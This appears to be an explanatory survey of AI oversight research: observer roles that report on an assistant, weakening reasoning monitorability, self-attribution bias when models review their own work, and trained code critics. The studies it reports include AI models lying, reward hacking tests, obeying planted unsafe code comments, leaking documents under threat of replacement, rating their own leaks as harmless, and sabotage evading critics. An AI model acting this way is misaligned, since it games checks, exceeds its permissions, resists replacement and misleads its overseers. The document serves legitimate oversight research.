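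The observer uses the assistant's weights and sees the conversation so far. The overseer can question the observer before the assistant replies, to predict what the assistant will do, or afterwards, to find out what it did. The assistant never sees these questions or the answers. This is similar to training a copy of the producer for a separate job, except that both roles share one set of weights, so training the observer can also change the assistant.

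Training had two stages, both on the model Qwen3.6-27B. In the first, the observer learned from about 50,000 worked examples. Half asked the observer to predict something about a coming reply, such as the opening phrase. For the other half, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to show some trait, for example to sound like a disappointed museum educator. They then removed the instruction and had the observer answer questions about the reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions and target answers from samples of the assistant's text. In 15.2% of the hidden-trait examples, the target answer mistakenly quoted a different reply from the one the observer saw.

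In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason before answering. For some questions, it had to estimate how often a behaviour would occur if the prompt were edited. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is its estimate and y is the rate measured by running the assistant. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate of 30% gets 0.99 and an estimate of 90% gets 0.51, so the observer does best by giving its honest estimate. For other questions, it had to pick out the assistant's likely behaviour from descriptions of what four other models had done. Throughout, the researchers repeatedly trained the assistant back towards its original outputs to stop it from drifting.

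They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that it hadn't trained on:

| Test | What the observer had to detect | Cases | Observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The assistant changed a moral judgement to agree with the user | 1,500 | 0.863 |
| Harm pressure | It changed a science answer because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | Its next step would cheat a software test | 40 | 0.985 |
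| WeirdChat | It claimed to be human, or to have run code that it hadn't | 400 | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | An irrelevant bet would shift its numerical estimate | 262 | 0.890 |

The correct answers for sycophancy, harm pressure and value leakage came from running the assistant repeatedly. In one harm-pressure case, the assistant chose answer B to a question about solvents in 12 of 15 neutral tries. When the user said that the answer would help with a weapon, it chose A in 4 of 5 tries. The researchers counted this as a lie because the assistant had departed from its own usual answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

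The observer had the highest average of the methods that the researchers compared:

| Who answers the overseer's question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the same model | 0.907 |
| The assistant itself, after similar training | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another, more capable model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A tool that reads the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
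| The same model reading the transcript as pasted text | 0.793 |
| The assistant, simply asked | 0.776 |

Without special training, the assistant was a worse source on its own conduct than another model reading the transcript, but training reversed the order. Using a separate role added 0.03 over training the assistant directly, perhaps because an observer can learn to be accurate without also having to please the user. However, the observer, unlike the assistant, also had a short round of training on answers with XML tags. The tests used tagged answers too, so the format may account for some of the gap.

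General honesty training scored 0.864, but it came closer to the observer when the researchers also added a prompt asking for complete honesty. The best version then reached 0.884. It matched or beat the observer on sycophancy, harm pressure and WeirdChat and was slightly behind on reward hacking, and both averaged about 0.91 across these four tests. Nearly all of the remaining difference came from value leakage, where it scored 0.767 against the observer's 0.890. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of an observer without building one.

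Training the observer also affected the assistant. When the researchers generated new test cases from the retrained assistant and asked it about its behaviour, its AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The ability to report may have carried over from the observer to the assistant, or the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise. An outside model reading the new transcripts improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, which suggests that easier transcripts weren't the main cause.

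The ranking depends on how the models answer. For the scores above, the researchers made each model answer immediately and measured the probability it assigned to each option. When the models could reason first and then state a percentage, the observer scored 0.719 before the reinforcement learning and 0.823 after it, while the outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.822. An overseer who wants to see the reasons behind a verdict would have done about as well with the outside model. The researchers suspect that stated percentages lose information because they are too coarse, and a better format might restore the observer's lead.

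These results all come from one 27-billion-parameter model, and the researchers switched off its written reasoning when they collected the transcripts. The reward-hacking score is based on 20 bad cases and 20 good ones. Every test has a small set of fixed answers, and the researchers didn't measure whether the observer's free-form answers are accurate. That is a serious gap if the observer is to be used as an explainer, especially since Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained open-ended explanations. The researchers also didn't test the observer on a model with a hidden objective. They acknowledge that misalignment in the assistant might spread to the observer, since the two roles share weights, and they advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade them.

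### Did privileged access produce the observer's lead?

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* attributes part of the observer's lead to privileged access. The main evidence is that its researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the observer's data about Qwen. According to the main text, they scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below 0.907. (The appendix gives no score above 0.663 for Inkling-Small, but the difference hardly affects the argument.)

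Both models also scored far below GLM-5.3, which had no such training and no access to Qwen's activations but still reached 0.828, so lack of access can't explain the difference. On WeirdChat, the two trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63, barely better than guessing, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.995. The lies in WeirdChat are often plain from the text, so a model that can't detect them has a more basic problem than missing activations. In one example, the assistant tells another player of an online game that it is a "real, flesh-and-blood player" living in Singapore.

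The training may have suited these models badly, or they may have handled the answer format badly. The value-leakage test gives a hint of a format problem. The researchers checked that a model put at least 95% of its probability on the permitted answers, and Inkling-Small failed this check in every case in the half of the test that asks about a bet already in the prompt. Scores for the two outside models before training would show whether the training helped or harmed them.

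The harm-pressure results also fit poorly with the access explanation. The question in this test is whether the assistant believed its own answer, and access to its computation should be most useful for that. Yet one version of Inkling-Small scored 0.851, compared with 0.814 for the observer. Skill can make up for lack of access here, because a model that knows some chemistry can notice a wrong answer and suspect a lie without any information about what the assistant believed. With only 146 cases, though, the difference may be noise.

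Better evidence comes from a smaller test, in which each method was given only the user's prompt and had to predict features of the assistant's reply. With no extra training, the assistant got 58% of 489 questions right, and GLM-5.3 got 48%. The assistant's model scored 50% when it received the prompt as pasted text and answered questions about "the assistant" in the third person. The observer got 63%, and the tool that reads activations did best, with 71%. So the model does seem to contain useful information about what it is about to write. But the producer ought to have an edge on this kind of question, since predicting its own opening words is close to starting the reply. The test is weaker evidence of whether a model can explain a finished patch.

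A fairer test would train GLM-5.3 on the observer's data, or train two models on each other as well as on themselves, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Another useful test would show the observer transcripts written by another model. If the observer's lead came from access to the assistant's computation, it should shrink on those transcripts. Until such tests are run, the experiment is good evidence that training makes a model much better at answering questions about its conduct, but weak evidence that only the producer could have learned to do this.

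### When the written reasoning reveals less

A model's written reasoning has been one of the more useful things a developer can give an outside model, but it may be losing value. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading Astra's reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. According to the system card (OpenAI's safety report), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested the model with and without incentives to evade the monitor. The card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

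This mainly weakens the case for an outside model. Monitors get less information from Astra's reasoning than they did from GPT-5.6 Sol's, and giving them more of the same text won't solve the problem. The producer also loses something, because it uses its earlier reasoning when it explains its work, but it still has its activations. That makes a method like the observer more attractive, if it really can use those activations. The observer's tests give some idea of what outside models can do without written reasoning, because most of the transcripts contained none and GLM-5.3 still reached 0.828. The researchers didn't compare the observer with a monitor that could read the assistant's reasoning, so they can't say how much that would have helped.

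Self-reports don't become more trustworthy when the written reasoning reveals less, though. An overseer who asks Astra why it chose a new reference number for each retry now has less text to check the reply against. The record of actions will still show whether the agent ran the tests. But the overseer will find it harder to learn whether the agent knew that customers might pay twice, and so whether the omission from its summary was a mistake or deliberate.

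## Does a model go easy on its own work?

A model that notices the double charge in its patch and does not try to hide it may still judge the problem too leniently because the patch is its own. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Researchers measure this bias by keeping the work fixed and changing only how they present it to the model.

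People often confuse a model going easy on its own work with *self-preference*, the tendency to choose its own answer over somebody else's. A model that prefers its own payment patch to a rival's may be biased, or its patch may be better. A model may also approve a faulty patch because it doesn't understand the risk. This is a separate problem, since the model will approve the patch in any conversation, whoever wrote it.

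### One patch, three places in the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none newer than August 2025. The models judged work in three arrangements. In the *same turn*, the model wrote a patch and rated it in one reply. In a *later turn*, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user asked for a rating. In the *fresh context*, which served as the baseline, the user pasted the patch into a new conversation and asked for a rating.

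One task used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. The model's ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Given one passing and one failing patch, the model ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context and 11 times in 100 in the same turn.

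The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches, where the overseer most needed criticism, than for passing ones. If the model had added a point to its rating of every patch it wrote, the ranking of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC.

These AUROCs come from one model's ratings, not an average over all ten, and the paper is inconsistent about which model. The rater is GPT-5 in a caption, where it rates its own patches, but Claude Sonnet 4 in the main text. The baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a model that only reads the code. A commenter on *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how informative such ratings are. The drop between arrangements is therefore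 more informative than the baseline.

In another coding task, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes but asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so a careful reviewer should have been wary of all of them. In one setting, self-attribution made the reviewing model five times as likely to approve such a patch. Khullar and colleagues don't name the model behind this figure, and an overseer can't tell from the ratio alone how common the approvals were, because a fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

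The computer-use tasks were text simulations in which models handled emails, links and system notifications. In one, an assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of an actual leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Such extreme reversals were infrequent, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

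Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task. The tasks were short and simple, and the researchers didn't study the many-turn sessions that developers have with coding agents.

### The conversation matters more than the label

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote the work changes its rating. In a fresh context, they told each model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Placing the patch in the model's own earlier turn had a much larger effect. An overseer who moves the work to a new conversation can therefore say truthfully who wrote it without changing the rating much. But the researchers varied the wording only in fresh contexts, so they haven't shown that adding "another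 model wrote this" to the original conversation would remove the bias.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models to rate sets of story ingredients. Models had picked the sets from a fixed list of 200, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen them. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had really picked them. That is about 7% of the scale's range, not far from the half-point in 10 that Khullar and colleagues considered weak. The two studies roughly agree on the size of the effect, and their conclusions seem opposite mainly because the researchers differ on how important it is.

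Labeling work as the model's own doesn't always raise its scores, either. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on rechecking earlier verdicts. Telling the model that a verdict was its own, or someone else's, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Leaving the label out has no downside, but it's a small precaution compared with changing the conversation.

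The bias is also easy to miss in testing. Developers like to test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples, which they can label once and reuse, but those examples usually come from people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues used patches written by another model, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the same-turn and later-turn formats. A developer who set a cut-off based on that result would let through more bad patches than expected once the model started reviewing its own.

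If the caption is right, GPT-5 wrote the patches in both cases and only the rater changed, from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two raters. Better evidence comes from a grid in which models rated their own patches and one another's. The inflated ratings were concentrated where a model rated its own work. This also makes it less likely that the later-turn format raises scores by itself, because it would then have raised the scores of other models' patches too. In some computer-use scenarios, however, models were also lenient about actions that the researchers had written and placed in the models' turn.

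When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of code, the bias didn't consistently decline with longer reasoning, though it weakened in some cases. The researchers suspect that a long stretch of reasoning makes the exchange less like the one in which the model produced the work.

### How earlier findings have held up

Interest in the subject grew out of work on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) distinguished this from a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. They found that models which were better at recognising their own summaries tended to favour them more. They used "self" only as shorthand for the same underlying model, which might have no notion of itself.

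Later researchers have measured a considerably smaller effect. A model tends to be a poor judge of questions it got wrong, and a poor judge will often vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from favouritism. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how strongly the judge favoured its own. Then they swapped in another model's inferior answer to the same question, measured again, and counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer.

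On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62% of its vote, about 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging, which also gives votes to other models' wrong answers. When they repeated the summarisation experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries. The remaining self-preference was mostly in larger models and on particular tasks.

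Chae and colleagues reached a similar result without labels. Most of their judges gave their own selections higher scores, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings.

These corrections don't apply to self-attribution bias, because the rated patch is identical in both conversations. A more closely related effect is the *self-correction blind spot*, which Tsui (2025) measured in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui put the same error, which could be as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. A model that fixes 80 of 100 errors in users' messages, but only 28 of the same errors in its own replies, has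 a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models clearly had the knowledge to fix many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data, since the example answers used to train such models rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, which do contain corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

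Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning doesn't remove leniency. Both findings could be true, because Tsui measured whether a model corrects itself as it keeps writing, while Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates finished work. A reasoning model could fix more of its errors as it writes and still be lenient about those that remain. Tsui's comparison also changed more than the apparent author. A user's wrong answer invites a reply, whereas nobody asks the model to check its own unfinished sentence. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation.

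### What a fresh context fixes, and what it leaves

Opening a new conversation is an easy way to remove most self-attribution bias. In the comparison on LessWrong, models in fresh contexts showed little systematic leniency toward their own patches. The overseer can also paste in the full log, but the model must then reprocess it, whereas it can reuse its earlier computation to answer a follow-up question in the original conversation.

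This matters for confessions, the separately rewarded admissions described in the previous section. A commenter on the LessWrong post who works on confessions said they use the later-turn format, and accepted that models go easier on themselves in that format. Rewarding accuracy may counteract the leniency, but a developer would have to test this on the model's own misbehaviour.

Less leniency doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer finds more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them:

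| Who reviewed the work | Share of errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, one review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh context did clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, but its lead over a single self-review could easily be chance. Every arrangement missed more than 70% of the errors. The experiment has serious weaknesses. The reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and those in fresh contexts were in English, and Song had to discard one set of results because its origin was uncertain. An overseer can still conclude that a second review is better done in a new conversation, but not that this makes the model a good reviewer.

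Errors that models make on their own are even harder for them to catch. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematical and factual answers, then showed them to the same models as somebody else's. They caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes, so changing the apparent author helped little. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and failed to use it.

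A fresh copy of a model also keeps the model's tastes, because it has the same weights and training. One theory is that models prefer their own text because they find it the most predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge, and some favouritism remained, more on coding than on health questions. In *AgentLens* (2026), two judges from different model families compared coding agents. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the agent from the other's family. Half of this favouritism came from scores for how pleasant the agent was to work with, which is a matter of taste.

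How strict a model is in general can affect its scores more than favouritism towards its own work. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that work with images and text graded their own and one another's conversations. On average, a model gained 2.6 percentage points from grading itself, but the harshest and most lenient graders were 32 points apart. The weakest model gained the most, 12.9 points. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that AI agents reviewing research papers differed more in severity than in favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical conversations, Claude Opus even scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did. An overseer who replaces a self-review with another model's review should therefore check how strict the new reviewer is before drawing conclusions from a lower score.

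Reviewing the payment patch in a new conversation helps if the model that wrote it can spot the double charge but judges it too leniently. If the model can't recognise that a charge may have succeeded even though the reply was lost, it will probably approve the patch in the new conversation too, and a different model will help only if it can recognise this. A new conversation also doesn't prevent deliberate leniency, because the model might still recognise the patch as its own.

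## How well do trained critics find flaws, and can a critic be weaker than the author?

A fresh copy of the producer isn't committed to defending the payment patch, but it isn't specifically directed to look for faults in it either. A developer can train a critic to do only that. The critic has failed if it misses the double charge, however well it describes the retry logic, whereas an explainer can leave out the double charge and still give a clear, accurate account of the patch.

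Overseers can also check criticisms one at a time, whereas one wrong sentence in an explanation may make the reader misunderstand the whole patch. If a critic raises five objections and three are mistaken, the overseer can discard those three and act on the other two. A critic can therefore be wrong fairly often and still be useful. But the overseer can't check an objection the critic never raised, so an empty list is only weak evidence that the patch is sound.

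### Learning to criticise from examples

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to answer questions about short texts in a few sentences. They paid people, known as labelers, to write critiques of the answers, and trained the models to imitate these critiques. Labelers then judged the models' own critiques, and the models learned to predict those judgements, which let the researchers rank the critiques by likely helpfulness.

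To test whether the model's critiques were useful, the researchers asked labelers to list as many flaws in an answer as they could, either alone or with eight of the critiques to read. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Because people who see a list of objections may accept some wrong ones, the researchers also had labelers write answers with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. Help didn't make them noticeably more likely to accept wrong objections, since the people who wrote these answers judged 73% of the critiques labelers made alone to be valid and 71% of those made with help.

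Some of the answers came from the same model that wrote the critiques. Labelers found flaws in 54% of these answers on their own and in 78% with the model's help. So a model can help people find flaws in its own work, at least after it has been trained to. But most of the extra flaws were minor, and even with help the labelers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The task took them ten minutes at most.

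### Noticing a flaw without naming it

A model may detect that work is bad without being able to explain why. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of patches in training that hurried changes to payment code often get reverted. It gives the payment patch an 85% chance of having a serious bug. When the overseer asks why, it replies that the timeout settings need better names. The model is right that the patch is bad, but its critique is useless because it relied on a statistical pattern and never found the double charge.

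Saunders and colleagues suspected that something similar happened with their summaries. A model might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to have flaws. People also make some judgements easily but struggle to explain them, such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph.

To measure this, the researchers compared three abilities on the same scale. In each case the model wrote answers to a question, and people rated the quality of the answer that came out:

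- *Generating*: take one answer as it comes.
- *Discriminating*: take two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critiquing*: take two answers, have the model criticise both, have a person judge how serious the valid criticisms are, and keep the answer with the less serious ones.

When a model picks better answers by discriminating than by critiquing, it has detected flaws that its critiques didn't convey to the person. This happened with the summaries, and the gap stayed about the same size as the models grew. Critiquing did better on simple addition and on reading-comprehension questions. But the comparison unfairly favors critiquing, because someone else (or a program, on the simple tasks) removes the critic's invalid criticisms, while nothing filters the discriminator's mistakes.

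An overseer could therefore ask the model to estimate the chance of a serious bug as well as write a critique. If the estimate is high but the model can identify only trivial bugs, the overseer has reason to look more closely.

Critiques may also expose flaws that verdicts miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet. People would label code with this hole as safe, and a model trained on their labels would do the same. A critic might still describe the hole, because it has learned what kinds of objections people can confirm once they see them.

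### Planting bugs to train a better critic

A model that learns only by imitation is unlikely to raise an objection that no labeler would have thought of. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead and applied it to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, came out of a process with five steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and planted subtle bugs in it. For each bug, they wrote the comment that a good reviewer would have made. They could test their bugs on an existing critic model, and the researchers asked for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
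2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made up of their own notes. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, which are objections too trivial to be worth raising.
3. The researchers trained a *reward model*, which predicts how contractors would rank a critique.
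4. They trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. When the critic reviewed new code, a search program made it quote a passage and comment on it, four times over. The program sampled 4 versions in the first round and kept the best 2, then sampled 4 continuations of each in the next three rounds, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.

The search chose the critique with the highest value of *reward-model score + bonus × number of passages quoted*. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

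Models make plenty of mistakes by themselves, but planted bugs make critiques easier to judge. A contractor who reads unaltered code doesn't know which bug a critique should mention, and so may prefer a fluent critique to a correct one. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but the code just checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name would also pass. An overseer can quickly confirm this by trying "/safedir2", without understanding the rest of the program.

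Contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human reviews in 63% of comparisons on code where ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers could have been hired, and that these reviewers sometimes didn't know the software library the code used.

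McAleese and colleagues also trained critics of several sizes. They estimate that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to miss as few planted bugs as the specially trained critic. This is a rough extrapolation, and it favors the critic, which had trained on this kind of bug. They note that planted bugs differ considerably from those that models produce naturally.

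Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. The edited reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than purely human reviews. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly contributed by filtering its objections.

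CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models it competed with started from the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights. CriticGPT then had less further training than ChatGPT, and on different material, so the result is good evidence for giving criticism to a separately trained copy. It isn't evidence that a different model would do better, because the experiment didn't include one. The code was also short and fitted in a single file, so reviewing it was easier than reviewing a 600-line patch to a payment service.

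### Training against test results

Paying contractors to plant bugs is slow, and newer methods often use software tests instead. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to read the record of a coding agent's work and judge it with a yes or no. The model gets a reward of +1 if its answer matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't, so nobody has to rank critiques. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic alongside a model that writes code, and also uses the results of running the code to train the critic. Remaining errors fell in all seven categories its researchers examined, and the largest relative reductions were between 28% and 34%.

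Test results are clear, but they cover only the behavior tested. The payment patch came with 14 passing tests, none of which covered a lost reply. A critic rewarded for predicting those results would learn to approve the patch. The method also needs tests for every training example, and *ExecuCritic* acknowledges that changes to documentation or code structure would require some substitute.

A yes-or-no reward is also a problem for an overseer who wants reasons, because a model could earn it by giving the right answer for a bad reason. *SWE-Critix* first trains its model on written reasoning, but its reinforcement learning then rewards only the final answer. That second stage does not help close the gap between noticing a flaw and naming it.

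### A reviewer with the same weights as the author

By late 2025, critics of this kind were in routine use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It can search the whole codebase and run code. A GPT-5 model with these abilities caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines, and special training improved the results further.

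The reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are the same underlying model given different tasks. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues regard these rates as similar and conclude that the shared weights haven't meaningfully weakened oversight so far.

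That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is loose. A person may ignore a good comment on Codex's code because it is easier to throw the attempt away, or may be less careful with code they didn't write. And if the model misses the same problem as both author and reviewer, there is no comment to act on, so the rate isn't affected.

A second test measured the reviewer's recall on known problems. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code by Codex. When the researchers cut the amount of reasoning the reviewer could do, recall also fell faster on Codex's code. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a coding agent that removes the easy bugs before it submits its work, leaving only hard ones.

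The test can't separate these explanations. It also probably understates shared blind spots, because an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found the known problems and people had confirmed them. A mistake that every generation of the model overlooks would never have entered the test. Running another company's model on the same two sets of code would help, particularly if that model had also helped find the known problems.

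OpenAI does separate the checker that grades Codex's code during training from the reviewer that people see. The checker can be oversensitive because no person has to read its criticisms. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using it as the reviewer too. A coding model might learn habits that the checker scores highly, and a reviewer that scored code the same way would then be worse at judging the result.

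### How often people act on a critic's comments

Many pull requests written by AI agents get little recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review, though someone may have looked at them without commenting. Of those with a review, 59% had comments only from other agents or from the agent that wrote the code.

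When an AI agent reviews agent-written code, the reviewer and the author are often the same agent. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects. In 928 of them, an agent opened the review of agent-written code, and in 94% of those cases the same agent had written the code.

Researchers can't easily tell whether each comment was correct, so they measure what people did about it. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined comments by three agents on Python projects. Their result looks far better than that of Zhong and colleagues:

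| Study | What counted as success | Share of AI comments or suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marked the comment as resolved, or said they had dealt with it | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after the comment | 53% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the code that the reviewer suggested | 17% |

The three studies cover different agents and projects, but much of the difference probably comes from their definitions. A developer may mark a comment as resolved just to clear it from the screen, and one who agrees there is a bug may fix it differently than the critic suggested. Even so, 17% is low, since the same projects adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions were also followed by larger increases in code size and complexity.

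These figures show that people spend a good deal of time reading critic comments that lead to no change. They don't measure the critic's precision, because people can act on a false alarm or ignore a real bug.

### Invented flaws and nitpicks

Training a model to find flaws also gives it an incentive to invent them. In the CriticGPT experiments, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Even after training, CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked at a rate the researchers called "still quite high". An overseer who believes an invented bug may break working code while trying to fix it.

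Trębacz and colleagues decided to accept slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug will take up 60 minutes of a developer's time if nobody catches it now, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. Comments break even at about a 21% chance of being right, so the critic should report serious bugs even when it is quite doubtful about them. If a spelling mistake would take only 4 minutes to deal with later, even a comment that is certainly right loses a minute. If a bug would charge thousands of customers twice, the critic should report it at far lower confidence.

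The right setting thus depends on the work, and OpenAI lets developers give the reviewer their own guidelines. A strict setting can also make deliberate sabotage easier to miss, because a critic that reports only high-confidence findings may leave out a subtle fault it detected with less confidence.

Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. The most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong and that the developer had made the choice on purpose. The second kind of mistake comes from missing context. Unlike the producer, a critic in a fresh conversation may not know that the user asked for an unusual design. Comments that included a code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long, complex ones were less likely to be. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research finding that reviews of agents'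 pull requests focus more on style than on deeper concerns.

### When checking is easier than producing

A critic weaker than the producer can work only if finding or confirming a fault takes less skill than doing the job. Some problems have this property almost by definition. In one exercise, Saunders and colleagues gave a model a long list of conditions on nine variables and asked for values that satisfy all of them. One condition was "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". The model's answer set g to true and both f and a to false, which fails that condition. Anyone can see this by looking up three values, but finding values that satisfy the whole list may mean trying hundreds of combinations.

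The advantage is smaller when the answer has no fault, because the checker must go through every condition on the list before approving it. Code rarely comes with such a list, so a critic has to think of the conditions itself. A weaker model may never consider, for example, what happens if the reply is lost after the charge succeeds. A weak critic's objections can therefore be more useful than its approval.

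For some tasks, checking the work is no easier than doing it. Checking a long calculation may mean doing it again. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. To judge it, an overseer has to answer hard economic questions, and the answers may depend on how the climate will change. Some faults are also hard to locate, such as a bug that arises from how five files work together when each file looks fine alone.

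A coding model usually explores many options before it settles on a patch, while a critic needs only one good objection. In the OpenAI recall test, the reviewer found many of the known serious problems using a small fraction of the author's compute. But the reviewer was as capable as the author, so the test doesn't show that a weaker model could do the same. A small model may not understand payment systems, for example, even with plenty of time.

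### Small critics for large models

Recent experiments have paired weak critics with stronger producers. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic read the agent's record, checked it for 12 types of error, and gave a sentence or two of general advice. For example, it might point out that the agent kept repeating a command that failed every time, which takes much less skill to notice than the bug takes to fix.

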